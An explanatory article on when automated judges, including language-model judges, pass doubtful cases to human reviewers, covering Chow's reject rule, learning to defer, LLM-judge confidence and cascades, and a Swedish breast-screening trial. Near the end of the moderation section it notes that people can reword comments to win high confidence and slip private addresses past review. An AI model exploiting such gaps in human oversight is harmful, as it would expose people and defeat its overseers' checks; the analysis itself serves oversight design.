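# Sending doubtful AI judgements to human reviewers, and the limits of human review at scale

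## How an automated judge decides which cases a person should see

Organisations with more cases than their staff can read often let a computer program judge most of them and pass the rest to people. Banks do this with suspicious payments, and social networks do it with posts that may break their rules. People cost more than the program and take longer, so the organisation has to choose which cases they see. Engineers have had a one-line rule for this choice since the 1950s, and most of the trouble in practice comes from the quantities that go into it.

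A newspaper might use a language model to check the 10,000 comments that readers post on its website each day. The model judges each comment "acceptable" or "breaks the rules" and estimates how likely that verdict is to be right. The newspaper acts on most verdicts at once and sends a few hundred comments a day to moderators, who decide for themselves.

The language model in this arrangement is an *automated judge*, a model that gives a verdict on a case. The moderators are *reviewers*, trained people who check verdicts or decide cases the judge passes to them. *Escalation* means passing a case from the judge to a reviewer, or from one reviewer to a more senior one. Each verdict comes with a number for the judge's *confidence*, its estimate of the probability that the verdict is right. With a language model, one way to get this number is to ask the same question several times and measure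 how far the answers agree. The estimate can be poor. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a well-calibrated judge gives a thousand verdicts at 90% confidence, about 900 are right.

*Stakes* means the harm done by a wrong verdict that nobody corrects. They are low when a rude joke stays up for a day and high when a comment gives out a private person's home address. The *threshold* is the level of confidence or risk at which the newspaper escalates a case. Moving it changes *coverage*, the share of cases that the judge settles without a reviewer. *Review capacity* is the number of cases that reviewers can examine properly in a given period, and it sets a minimum for coverage. If there are 10,000 comments and reviewers can properly examine 400, the judge has to settle at least 96% of the comments, even if some of its verdicts are doubtful.

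### From cheque readers to "learning to defer"

In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at Burroughs, worked out when a machine that reads magnetic-ink numerals on cheques and other business documents should name a smudged character and when it should reject it. He assigned a penalty to each outcome, highest for a misreading, lower for a rejection and lowest for a correct reading. Penalties for misreadings could also differ, since taking a four for an asterisk may do less harm than taking it for a nine. In a second paper, in 1970, he reduced the decision to a single threshold and proposed a rescan or "manual inspection" for rejected characters. Chow gave every rejection the same penalty and did not specify who would inspect the character or how well. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) included the human decision-maker's performance in the calculation and called the approach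 "learning to defer". They proved that the older approach is the special case in which the human does equally well on every case. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) gave a method for training a model and its escalation rule together, and proved that the ideal solution to the training problem is also the best possible division of cases between model and expert.

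### The rule

Let *p* be the judge's confidence in a verdict, *L* the loss from an uncorrected error, and *c* the cost of one review. Reviewers also make mistakes, so let *r* be the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong verdict and *w* the chance that a reviewer overturns a correct one.

If the newspaper lets the verdict stand, the verdict is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If the newspaper escalates, an error can survive by two routes. The verdict may be wrong and the reviewer may miss it, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). Or the verdict may be right and the reviewer may overturn it, which has probability *pw*. Either way the newspaper bears the cost *L*, and it has paid *c* for the review as well. The *value of review* is the loss that a review should prevent, minus what the review costs. Subtracting the expected loss with a review from the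 expected loss without one gives

(1 − *p*)*rL* − *pwL* − *c*

and a review is worth having when this is above zero. So the newspaper should escalate when

(1 − *p*)*rL* − *pwL* > *c*.

A perfect reviewer corrects every error and never changes a correct judgement to a wrong one, so *r* = 1 and *w* = 0, and the condition simplifies to 1 − *p* > *c*/*L*. If a review costs 1 and an error costs 10, review is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 10%. If an error costs 500, the threshold falls to 0.2%.

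This is Chow's rule, as given in a 1970 paper: reject a character when the probability of the most likely reading falls below 1 − *t*. Here *t* is how much more a rejection costs than a correct reading, divided by how much more an error costs than a correct reading. If correct readings cost nothing, *t* is *c*/*L*. Chow also showed that, at the threshold, one more rejection removes *t* errors. With *t* at 0.1, the newspaper's last ten reviews catch one error, and the other nine are of verdicts that were already right. Earlier rejections remove more errors than later ones. When only two verdicts are possible, a calibrated judge that picks the more likely one never has a confidence below one half, so no case is worth escalating once a review costs more than half as much as an error.

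Reviewers are seldom perfect, and the full formula shows how accurate they have to be. Suppose a reviewer decides correctly with probability *a*, whether or not the judge was right. Then *r* = *a* and *w* = 1 − *a*, and the condition becomes *a* − *p* > *c*/*L*. The reviewer has to be more likely than the judge to decide that kind of case correctly, by a margin that covers the cost of the review. If reviews are free, the condition reduces to the rule that Mozannar and Sontag derive, which is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model.

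Low confidence is a poor reason to escalate a case if the human reviewer is even less accurate than the model. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma but is very inaccurate on tumours without pigment. A rule based on confidence alone would send these tumours to a doctor. If the doctor is even less accurate on them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Conversely, if the doctor knows an illness well, the model should send the doctor even cases it is fairly confident about.

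### Ten thousand comments, four hundred reviews

The newspaper's comments fall into three groups. The figures are invented, with a review costing 1 and, to begin with, perfect reviewers.

| Comments | Number | Confidence *p* | Stakes *L* | Expected loss per comment | Expected loss for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 9,000 | 0.99 | 10 | 0.1 | 900 |
| Doubtful jokes and insults | 800 | 0.80 | 10 | 2 | 1,600 |
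| Possible home addresses, which the judge would let through | 200 | 0.95 | 500 | 25 | 5,000 |

Without review, the newspaper expects to lose 7,500 a day. Two thirds of that comes from the 200 possible addresses, even though the judge is 95% confident about each and is likely to be wrong about only ten.

With unlimited reviewers, the rule sends every doubtful comment and possible address to a person, because the expected loss in each case exceeds the cost of reading it. The judge's verdict stands in the clear cases, where the expected loss is only 0.1 each, less than the cost of reading them. The 1,000 reviews cost 1,000 in total, the clear cases leave an expected loss of 900, and coverage is 90%.

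Now suppose the moderators have time to review only 400 comments. An obvious policy is to send them the comments the judge is least confident about. All 400 are then doubtful jokes and insults, and the moderators see none of the comments that might contain an address. The judge is wrong about a fifth of the 400, so the moderators catch 80 errors. Each is worth 10, so the expected loss falls by 800, to 6,700.

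Choosing cases by the value of reviewing them gives a different list. Reading a possible address is worth 25 − 1 = 24, reading a doubtful joke is worth 2 − 1 = 1, and reading a clear case has negative value. So the 200 possible addresses come first, and doubtful comments fill the other 200 places. The moderators now catch 10 errors worth 500 each and 40 errors worth 10 each, which reduces the expected loss by 5,400, to 2,100. Both policies spend 400 on reviews, but this one catches 50 errors and the other catches 80. A manager who judged the moderators by the number of errors they found would therefore choose the other policy, even though its expected loss is more than three times as high.

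Changing a single confidence threshold does not fix this. To include the possible addresses, the newspaper would have to escalate all 1,000 comments at or below 95% confidence, and it would still need another way to choose 400 of them.

Reviewers' mistakes reduce the savings from both methods but don't change which one saves more. If the moderators correct only 60% of the wrong verdicts they see and never overturn a correct one, choosing cases by low confidence reduces the loss by 480, to 7,020, while choosing by value of review reduces it by 3,240, to 4,260.

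Moderators can also overturn right verdicts, and even a low rate of this mistake does a lot of harm because most verdicts that reach them are right. Suppose *r* is still 0.6 and the moderators overturn 3% of the right verdicts, each at a cost of 500. On a possible address, the expected gain from corrections is still 15, but the expected harm from overturning right verdicts is 0.95 × 0.03 × 500, or 14.25. The difference, 0.75, is less than the cost of the review. The difference for doubtful comments, 0.96, is also too small, so nothing is worth reviewing at this error rate.

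That result wrongly assumes that both kinds of mistake do equal harm here. The judge proposed to publish these comments, so a moderator who overturns a correct verdict takes down a harmless comment. That might be a loss of 10, while a missed address is a loss of 500. With these values, the loss from wrongly overturned verdicts drops to about 0.3, and each review is again worth more than 13 after subtracting its cost. The formula with one *L* is a simplification, and a serious application needs a separate value for each kind of mistake.

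In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) study a program that uses weather and river-flow data to predict whether the Columbia River is warmer than 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon. They assign a penalty of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert review. If the reviewer is always right, a day predicted to be safe is worth reviewing once the chance of error exceeds 1%, because an error would be a missed warm day. The threshold rises to 33% for a day predicted to be warm, because an error would only be a false alarm. Under one policy they tested, the program was already right on about 93% of the days sent for review, so reviewers had to be more accurate than that to raise overall accuracy.

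The value of a review depends on how easily the reviewer can correct the error, as well as on the risk and the stakes, so *r* in the formula varies from case to case. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Risk Is Not Review Value*. They assembled 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong by design, and allowed 144 reviews. One queue ranked the answers by the estimated chance of error. The other multiplied that chance by how fixable the error was and how much it mattered. It would also have divided by the cost of the review, but that was the same for every answer. Almost all the answers in both queues were wrong, but the queue ranked by risk contained about 43 errors that a reviewer could correct from the available evidence, while the queue ranked by value contained about 102.

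The experiment is better evidence for the principle than for any particular score. Park and colleagues assigned how fixable each error was by its type (a wrong number is easy to fix, an overstated conclusion is hard) and did not measure this on human reviewers. The total severity of unreviewed errors was also higher under their value ranking than under the risk ranking, because several of the gravest errors were hard to fix and so ranked lower. An organisation that can withdraw a doubtful answer without correcting it would want those errors near the top of the queue.

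Cases that look equally close to the decision threshold can differ in how uncertain they are. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, point out that a post's average expected harm may be far from that threshold while posts of its type vary so widely that the average is a poor guide to any one of them. A reviewer may do more good on such a post than on a borderline post of a predictable type.

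### Scarce reviewers and the price of a review

If the newspaper has room for only 400 reviews, it can find the best selection by acting as though each review cost more than it does. At a price of 2, reviewing a doubtful joke just breaks even because it saves exactly 2, while a possible address is still well worth reviewing. The newspaper therefore reviews all 200 addresses and fills the remaining 200 places with doubtful jokes. Half of the price is the moderator's time. The other half, which economists call a shadow price, is the benefit the newspaper gives up by not using the same place for another comment.

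The newspaper now escalates ordinary comments only when the chance of error reaches 20%, up from 10%, and possible addresses when it passes 0.4%, up from 0.2%. If illness cut review capacity to 150, the expected harm needed to justify a review would jump to 25, and reviewers would read none of the doubtful jokes and miss a quarter of the possible addresses.

At the same prices, the value of adding moderators depends on how many cases are already reviewed each day. Each of the first 200 daily reviews prevents a loss of 25, each of the next 800 prevents a loss of 2, and any review after that prevents a loss of 0.1 and costs 1. Yu and colleagues prove more generally that if an organisation always reviews the cases with the largest expected saving, each extra review saves no more than the one before it, and a larger budget adds cases without displacing any already selected.

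Reviewers' capacity also varies through the day, and the rule for escalating questions should take this into account. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) calculate the burden of each escalation for a language model that passes questions to experts who work through a queue. This burden includes the expert's time and the expected delay to later questions. The accuracy an answer needs to go out unreviewed therefore depends on the current backlog, and no more questions can be escalated when the queue is full.

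### What the rule takes for granted

The formula treats the judge's confidence as a true probability. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) observes that the true probabilities are usually unknown in real problems. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of verdict.

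Suppose the newspaper's judge is right about 97% of the clear comments instead of 99%. The expected loss from them rises from 900 to 2,700 a day, which cancels a third of what the best selection of 400 reviews had saved. Nobody at the newspaper would notice, because no moderator reads those comments. Chow's 1970 paper describes a convenient way to calculate a system's error rate from its rejections alone, without identifying any errors. But the calculation relies on the judge's probabilities being correct, and if the judge is overconfident, the calculated error rate will be too low.

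Escalation on its own does little to expose the problem. Saketos and colleagues note that a system learns whether an answer was right only when an expert has examined it. If early results make answers at some confidence level look more accurate than they are, the system accepts later answers at that level without review and stops collecting the evidence that would correct its estimate. Their algorithm therefore assumes the worst about any confidence level for which it has little evidence, which sends more cases to the experts at first. A simpler safeguard is a *random audit*, in which people review randomly chosen cases regardless of the judge's confidence. Checking even fifty clear comments a day would give the newspaper about 1,500 checked verdicts a month, more than enough to distinguish 97% accuracy from 99%.

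A more elaborate estimate of risk does not always work better than plain confidence. On 1,208 test days, Yu and colleagues compared escalation by the river program's own confidence with escalation by a second model, which used six kinds of signal to estimate the chance of error. The second model was slightly better at ranking days from safest to riskiest, but it cost 0.567 units a day, against 0.416 for plain confidence, and sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%. It did worse because of the 1% threshold for days that the program calls safe. At such low levels of risk, the estimates must be accurate in absolute terms as well as ranked correctly, and the second model had fewer than 1,200 days of data to learn from. These results come from one river and one task. When Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with twelve different prediction programs, the second model did better than raw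 confidence on six. At ten other measuring stations, a check for unfamiliar data flagged every day for review, which is safe only if the reviewers are perfect and have unlimited time.

Stakes are harder to measure than confidence, but large errors in them often leave the ranking unchanged. A possible address comes ahead of a doubtful joke as long as 5% of *L* exceeds 2, which means that *L*, the loss from publishing an address, must be more than 40. The newspaper put *L* at 500, so its estimate could be twelve times too high without changing which case comes first. The number of reviews worth paying for is more sensitive to such errors, since it depends on how all the stakes compare with a moderator's wages. Yu and colleagues describe their own loss values as illustrative and rerun the analysis with the loss from a missed warm day set at anything from 1 to 500.

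The formula also uses one *r* and one *w* for the whole day, which assumes that a moderator reads the four-hundredth comment as carefully as the first, and it assumes that reviewers will be available. Mozannar and Sontag recommend training the judge and the escalation rule together, so that a model of limited power can concentrate on the cases where the expert is weak and neglect those the expert will handle anyway. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), who study teams of fraud analysts in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, object that such a judge is worst at the cases meant for people, which it has to decide itself when the analysts are away or overloaded. They therefore train the two parts separately and bring in the analysts' workload limits only when assigning the day's cases. That seems the sounder choice for an organisation whose staffing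 varies from week to week, even if it gives up some accuracy on days when everyone is at work.

Finally, people can change *p* by rewording their comments, which the rule doesn't account for. A writer who discovers which phrasings the judge accepts with high confidence can use them to give out an address, and the comment is then among the 9,000 that no moderator reads.

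## AI judges of text that pass on what they are unsure of

A company that trains chatbots may have to compare a million pairs of answers to learn which version of its model writes better. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) puts the cost of a human judgement at $5 and a language model's at a cent or less, so companies give much of this work to language models. Some of these judges read a question and two answers and name the better one, while others score a single answer or check it against a source. Researchers usually count a verdict as right if it matches people's judgement of the same case.

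### Three sources of confidence

A language model writes by calculating a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. If a model acting as a judge has to reply "A" or "B", engineers can take the larger of the probabilities for those two tokens as its confidence. They can also ask the judge to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask for its answer several times, perhaps with different examples in the instructions each time, and measure how often the answers agree.

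For escalation, a judge's confidence must be calibrated and also lower for wrong verdicts than for right ones. Researchers measure the second property with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect score is 1, and a coin toss scores 0.5. A judge that is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence for every verdict is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its confidence doesn't help in choosing what to escalate.

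*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B as a judge on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. The judge's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 7 percentage points on average, the best calibration of the four methods compared for that judge. But its AUROC was 0.47, which means its stated confidence was no better than chance (0.5) at separating its correct judgements from its wrong ones.

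Token probabilities usually rank verdicts better than that, but they tend to be too high. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) found that GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on 72% of pairs from a set of chatbot answers. Its token probabilities differed from its accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points, mostly because they were too high. Some providers also do not give customers these probabilities.

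Recent evidence conflicts on whether a model's stated confidence is a useful signal of correctness. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested up to 18 models and found that stated confidence is now a better signal than token probabilities on leading commercial models released since 2025. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, obtained AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.91 from the probabilities that GPT-6 stated on three benchmarks. But *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that for five of six frontier models, stated confidence was either no useful guide to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models on 200 questions, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, though two models did better than the human tester.

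In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) gave a GPT-5.6 judge descriptions of weighted dice and asked it to predict the results of 100 rolls. When the description contained no information, the judge's stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100. When the judge was told only that the die was weighted, its confidence fell to 0.4, though its predictions were about equally wrong in both cases. Escalating the least confident predictions worked no better than choosing which ones to escalate at random.

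The task seems to matter as much as the model. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 agreed with human labels on only 56% of the general answers it checked without a source, yet its average confidence was 96%. An organisation therefore has to test its judge's confidence on its own cases. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces part of the problem to a small group of components in the models it studied that raise the stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct. Adjusting only ten of these components improved calibration considerably.

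Asking a judge the same question repeatedly has a different weakness, because a judge can be consistently wrong. Saha and colleagues show that a judge's marks vary from one run to the next, and much more for some answers than for others. By repeating the question most often where the marks varied most, they estimated the judge's own average mark with the same worst-case accuracy from about half as many queries. When Badshah and colleagues asked two small judges the same questions five times each, the majority verdict was 7 to 10 points more accurate than the verdict from their own method. But in five of six tests, the size of the majority was no better than chance at distinguishing right verdicts from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.5 or less).

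### A threshold with a guarantee

Jung and colleagues proposed a way to set the threshold using cases that people have already judged, without relying on the confidence being calibrated. If the confidence is poor, the judge settles fewer cases, but its verdicts should still agree with people as often as the user requires.

The user first chooses α, the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, and δ, the acceptable risk that the procedure will miss this target. People then label a calibration set, which had 500 cases in the main experiments. The procedure starts from a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and lowers it in steps. At each step it counts the verdicts above the threshold and the disagreements among them. From these counts it calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, which is the highest rate at which so few disagreements would still occur with probability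 δ. It stops when the bound rises above α and keeps the last threshold that passed.

Suppose α is 15% and δ is 10%. At one threshold, the judge settles 200 of the 500 cases and disagrees with people on 20, a rate of 10%. The upper bound on that rate is about 13.3%, which is below α, so the threshold passes. At a lower threshold, the judge settles 300 cases and disagrees with people on 39. That rate, 13%, is also below α, but its upper bound is about 15.8%, so the threshold fails.

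If λ is the chosen threshold, the guarantee is that

P(verdict matches the human label | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

with probability at least 1 − δ. The second probability concerns the luck of the calibration set. If many companies each drew their own 500 cases, at least 90% of them would end up with a threshold that really does keep disagreement to 15% or less. The caution matters in practice. On Chatbot Arena, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 random divisions of the data. When they set GPT-4-turbo's threshold by the observed disagreement rate alone, it met the target in only 54% of runs.

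They also devised a better confidence score, *Simulated Annotators*, to settle more cases. The judge answers each question five times, each time with instructions that include five examples of how one person chose between other pairs. The confidence is the judge's average probability for its preferred answer across the five runs. This cut GPT-4-turbo's average calibration gap from 22 points to under 10 and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72. Examples with randomly assigned choices reduced the gap to 11 points and gave an AUROC of 0.71, so most of the gain did not come from imitating real people. The real choices mattered more on a set of summaries, where they gave a gap of 4 points, compared with 8 for random ones.

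The last part is a cascade in which Mistral-7B, a small and cheap model, judges every case first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the case goes to GPT-3.5-turbo and then, if necessary, to GPT-4-turbo. Each later threshold is set using only the calibration cases that the earlier judges declined, and the risk δ is divided equally among the three judges. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence is also below its threshold, the cascade gives no verdict.

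With a target of 85% agreement on Chatbot Arena, the cascade settled 63.2% of pairs and agreed with people on 85.8% of them. It met the target in 91% of runs, which satisfies δ. GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on 78.5% of pairs when judging every pair. The two cheaper models gave more than four fifths of the cascade's verdicts, but the cascade still cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once per pair, because it ran five simulated annotators each time. With one simulated annotator, the cost fell to two thirds of GPT-4-turbo's, and coverage was 60.9%. The method is still current, but all these judges are models from 2024 or earlier, so the coverage figures are out of date.

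In a harder test, the calibration pairs and the test pairs contained answers from different chatbots. The target was still met, and the results show the drawbacks of stricter targets.

| Target agreement | Agreement reached | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75.3% | 91.4% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 90.8% |
| 85% | 85.2% | 55.4% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 31.8% | 90.7% |

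The user of this method chooses an error rate and has to accept however many escalations follow. The newspaper can review only 400 comments a day, so it has to limit escalations and accept the error rate that results. At 55% coverage, about 4,500 of its 10,000 comments would go to moderators.

### Answer order and a cheaper first judge

Judges often favor an answer because of its position, whether first or second. Badshah and colleagues correct for this in SCOPE by asking about each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and averaging the probabilities. If a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6 and the pair counts as doubtful. This score had a higher AUROC than Simulated Annotators in all six comparisons. It needs only two calls to the judge, but it requires access to token probabilities.

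SCOPE also sets its threshold differently. With a permitted error rate of 10%, each accepted verdict in the calibration set that matches the human label counts −0.1, each mismatch counts +0.9, and the total must be −1 or lower. So there must be at least nine matches for every mismatch, plus ten more. The resulting guarantee is weaker than that of Jung and colleagues because it limits only the average error rate over all the calibration sets a company might have drawn. A company with an unlucky set can have a higher error rate.

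With the error limit set at 10%, four open models from 2024 gave verdicts on between 43% and 58% of Chatbot Arena pairs, with average error rates of 9.7% to 9.9%. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding, the two smaller models gave verdicts on only 2% and 11%, and the guarantee held because they so rarely gave one.

Li and colleagues tested a cascade with 2026 models. The first judge was JEV, a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability for each possible label, with no explanation. In their tests it cost 4 cents per thousand judgements, against about $12 for GPT-6. JEV judged each pair in both orders. If its average confidence was at least 0.9, its verdict stood. Otherwise, GPT-6 judged the pair from scratch. On 1,610 pairs not used to set the threshold, JEV sent 31.5% to GPT-6, including 85% of the pairs JEV had judged wrongly.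 The cascade was right on 93.4% of pairs, against 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost.

The saving was smaller where JEV was weak. On 570 pairs from two new sets, JEV alone was right on 76% and GPT-6 on 90%. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it escalated 74% of pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost. Li and colleagues chose the escalation thresholds using 100 labelled pairs from each set and a pessimistic estimate of the accuracy lost, much as Jung and colleagues do. In simulations with about 100 labels, thresholds chosen this way lost more than two points of accuracy in about 5% of cases, compared with about 45% for thresholds based on the observed loss.

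JEV's confidence was less useful when the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one. Li and colleagues compared correct and incorrect answers to 500 prompts, written in plainer and more elaborate styles. The AUROC was 0.84 when both answers had the same style and 0.76 when the wrong answer was more elaborate. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would also miss more errors, since 7.9% of the verdicts at or above it were wrong when the wrong answer was more elaborate, compared with 1.5% when the right answer was.

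### Escalation to a model and escalation to a person

In all three studies the doubtful cases either went to another model or received no verdict. Li and colleagues list a final human review among the designs they did not test. Whether the second judge is a model or a person matters for *r*, the chance that it corrects a wrong verdict, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. GPT-6 repeated 15 of the 75 errors JEV made on 350 JudgeBench pairs. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared JEV with three inexpensive language models. These models repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors, so escalating to any of them would have corrected few of those errors.

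A person may not share these errors but can find the same cases hard. Jung and colleagues had three to five people judge each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs. On average, 90% of the people chose the majority answer on pairs that their cascade settled, and 81.5% did on pairs it declined. The second figure is not far above chance, since groups of this size would average between 69% and 75% if everyone tossed a coin. So the cascade was declining the right cases, but two reviewers may disagree about such a case.

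### What the guarantee leaves out

The guaranteed rate is an average over all accepted cases, and it applies to new cases only if they resemble the calibration set. A judge with 85% agreement overall could have 95% on cooking questions and 60% on medical ones. Li and colleagues saw this happen when they chose a threshold on a mixture of easy and hard pairs and used GPT-5.6 as the second judge. The cascade scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.6 alone on the easier set and 4.8 points lower on JudgeBench. Corrections to a judge's confidence may not transfer either. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) says earlier research on judges had not tested whether they do. In the study by Li and colleagues, one standard correction improved JEV's probabilities for factual checks but made them worse for both sets of answer pairs. The test with different chatbots in *Trust or Escalate* is encouraging,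 but all its questions came from the same website.

The guarantee also treats the human label as the truth. On Chatbot Arena, that label is one visitor's choice. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines three sets of human ratings that software researchers use to test AI judges. In one, six people rated how well programmers' notes described changes to their code. All six gave the same mark to only 8.5% of the notes, and the marks for about half of the notes differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

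Researchers often compare an AI judge with the median score of a human panel, but compare the panel's members with one another. This favors the judge, because the median is steadier than any one person's score. He et al. instead compared each person with the median of the others. The best judges from the original studies then did worse than people overall, and three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently do better. GPT-4-turbo still seemed better than people on disputed summaries of code, but so did a person put in the judge's place, so the advantage could come from how the disputed cases were selected.

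If people really disagree about a case, more labels will not remove the disagreement, and a reviewer's time may be better spent elsewhere. Lail separates this kind of uncertainty from the AI judge's uncertainty about what people think. He used 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people, and sent a tenth of them for further labels. Choosing the pairs with the most uncertainty about what people think removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels worked about as well, so the experiment does not yet justify the more complicated method.

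A third gap is that confident errors go unreviewed. In the Chatbot Arena test with the 85% target, accepted verdicts disagreed with people on about 9% of all pairs. The guarantee limits how many such errors occur, but not how serious they are. It also stops holding if writers adapt to the judge, because new cases would then differ from the calibration set.

### Human ratings of a planned sample

Kim, a statistician at Stanford, proposes a different use of reviewers. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, has the AI rate every case and people rate a sample, with a known chance of selection for each case. The aim is to estimate the average rating that people would have given to all the cases. Let *m* be the human rating predicted from the AI's rating, *y* the actual human rating and π the chance that a case is selected for review. The estimate is the average over all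 *N* cases of

*m* + (*y* − *m*)/π

where the second term is zero for cases that nobody reviewed. Suppose the AI approves 90% of 2,000 answers, and in a random sample its approval rate is 6 points higher than that of the reviewers. The estimate is then 84%. It is right on average even if the AI is a poor predictor, because the researchers control who is selected. A poor predictor only makes the estimate less precise.

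Kim also calculates how many reviews this takes. If an ordinary study would need *n*\* human ratings, and the AI's ratings explain a share *R*² of the variation in them, this approach needs at least *n*\*(1 − *R*²) reviews, however many cases the AI rates. With *n*\* = 200 and *R*² = 0.7, the minimum is 60, and 65 reviews are enough if the AI rates 2,000 cases. If the AI's ratings explain none of the variation, the study still needs all 200 reviews.

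More of the reviews should go to the kinds of case where the AI predicts people's judgements badly. In one example with two groups of 500 cases, *R*² is 0.8 in the first group and 0.3 in the second, and the plan that needs the fewest reviews takes 33 from the first and 61 from the second. In the examples Kim examined, planning this way saved at most about 13% of reviews compared with sampling both groups at the same rate, and often much less.

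This design does not identify which individual verdicts to correct, so it cannot replace escalation. Like a random audit, it checks cases that are not escalated, but it also uses the AI's ratings of all the other cases to get a more precise result from the same number of reviews. A company could escalate doubtful cases every day and use a planned sample to estimate how many errors remain. Kim's calculation relies on a pilot study to estimate *R*², and if the pilot overestimates it, the company will order too few reviews. The calculation also assumes that the human ratings are correct, so the estimate would miss any error that reviewers and the AI share.

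## Breast screening in Sweden: a risk score decides whether one or two doctors look

In breast screening, researchers can check reviewers' judgements against stronger evidence than another person's opinion. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious spot is cancer. Some of the cancers that reviewers miss are found within a year or two, and researchers can then count these.

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Nearly all the images are normal, and many countries are short of radiologists. A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether a computer's risk score could be used to decide which images need a second reading.

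### One reading or two

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara first scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In both groups, radiologists could take a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two of them decided whether to recall the woman for further tests.

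Transpara was calibrated to give each score to about a tenth of examinations, but *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 3,800 women, or 7.2%, scored 10. If a tenth had scored 10, about 1,500 more women would have had a second reader. Another 368 women received no score, mostly because the software failed, and had the standard two readings.

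The AI decided only how many radiologists read each mammogram. It settled no case by itself, so its coverage was zero. A second reading helps most where the first radiologist is most likely to have missed a cancer, and the risk score was used to estimate where that was. The AI group had 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group.

### Cancers found and cancers missed

The trial's main measure was the number of *interval cancers*, which are breast cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Some were visible on the mammogram, and others grew later. *Sensitivity* is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. *Specificity* is the share of women without cancer who were not recalled. The final results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity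 comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and the counts of readings and recalls come from Hernström and colleagues.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
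| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 29% more cancers per thousand women in the AI group, with only 83 more recalls. The share of recalled women who had cancer, called the *precision* of a recall, therefore rose from 25.5% to 30.5%.

### "12 per cent fewer" and "no worse"

The trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88, which Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported as 12% fewer. The difference is 11 cancers among more than 100,000 women, and if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios that fit the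 data reasonably well, runs from 0.65 to 1.18, or from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Hall (2026) wrote of "significant decreases" in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval Breast Cancer*, but an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant.

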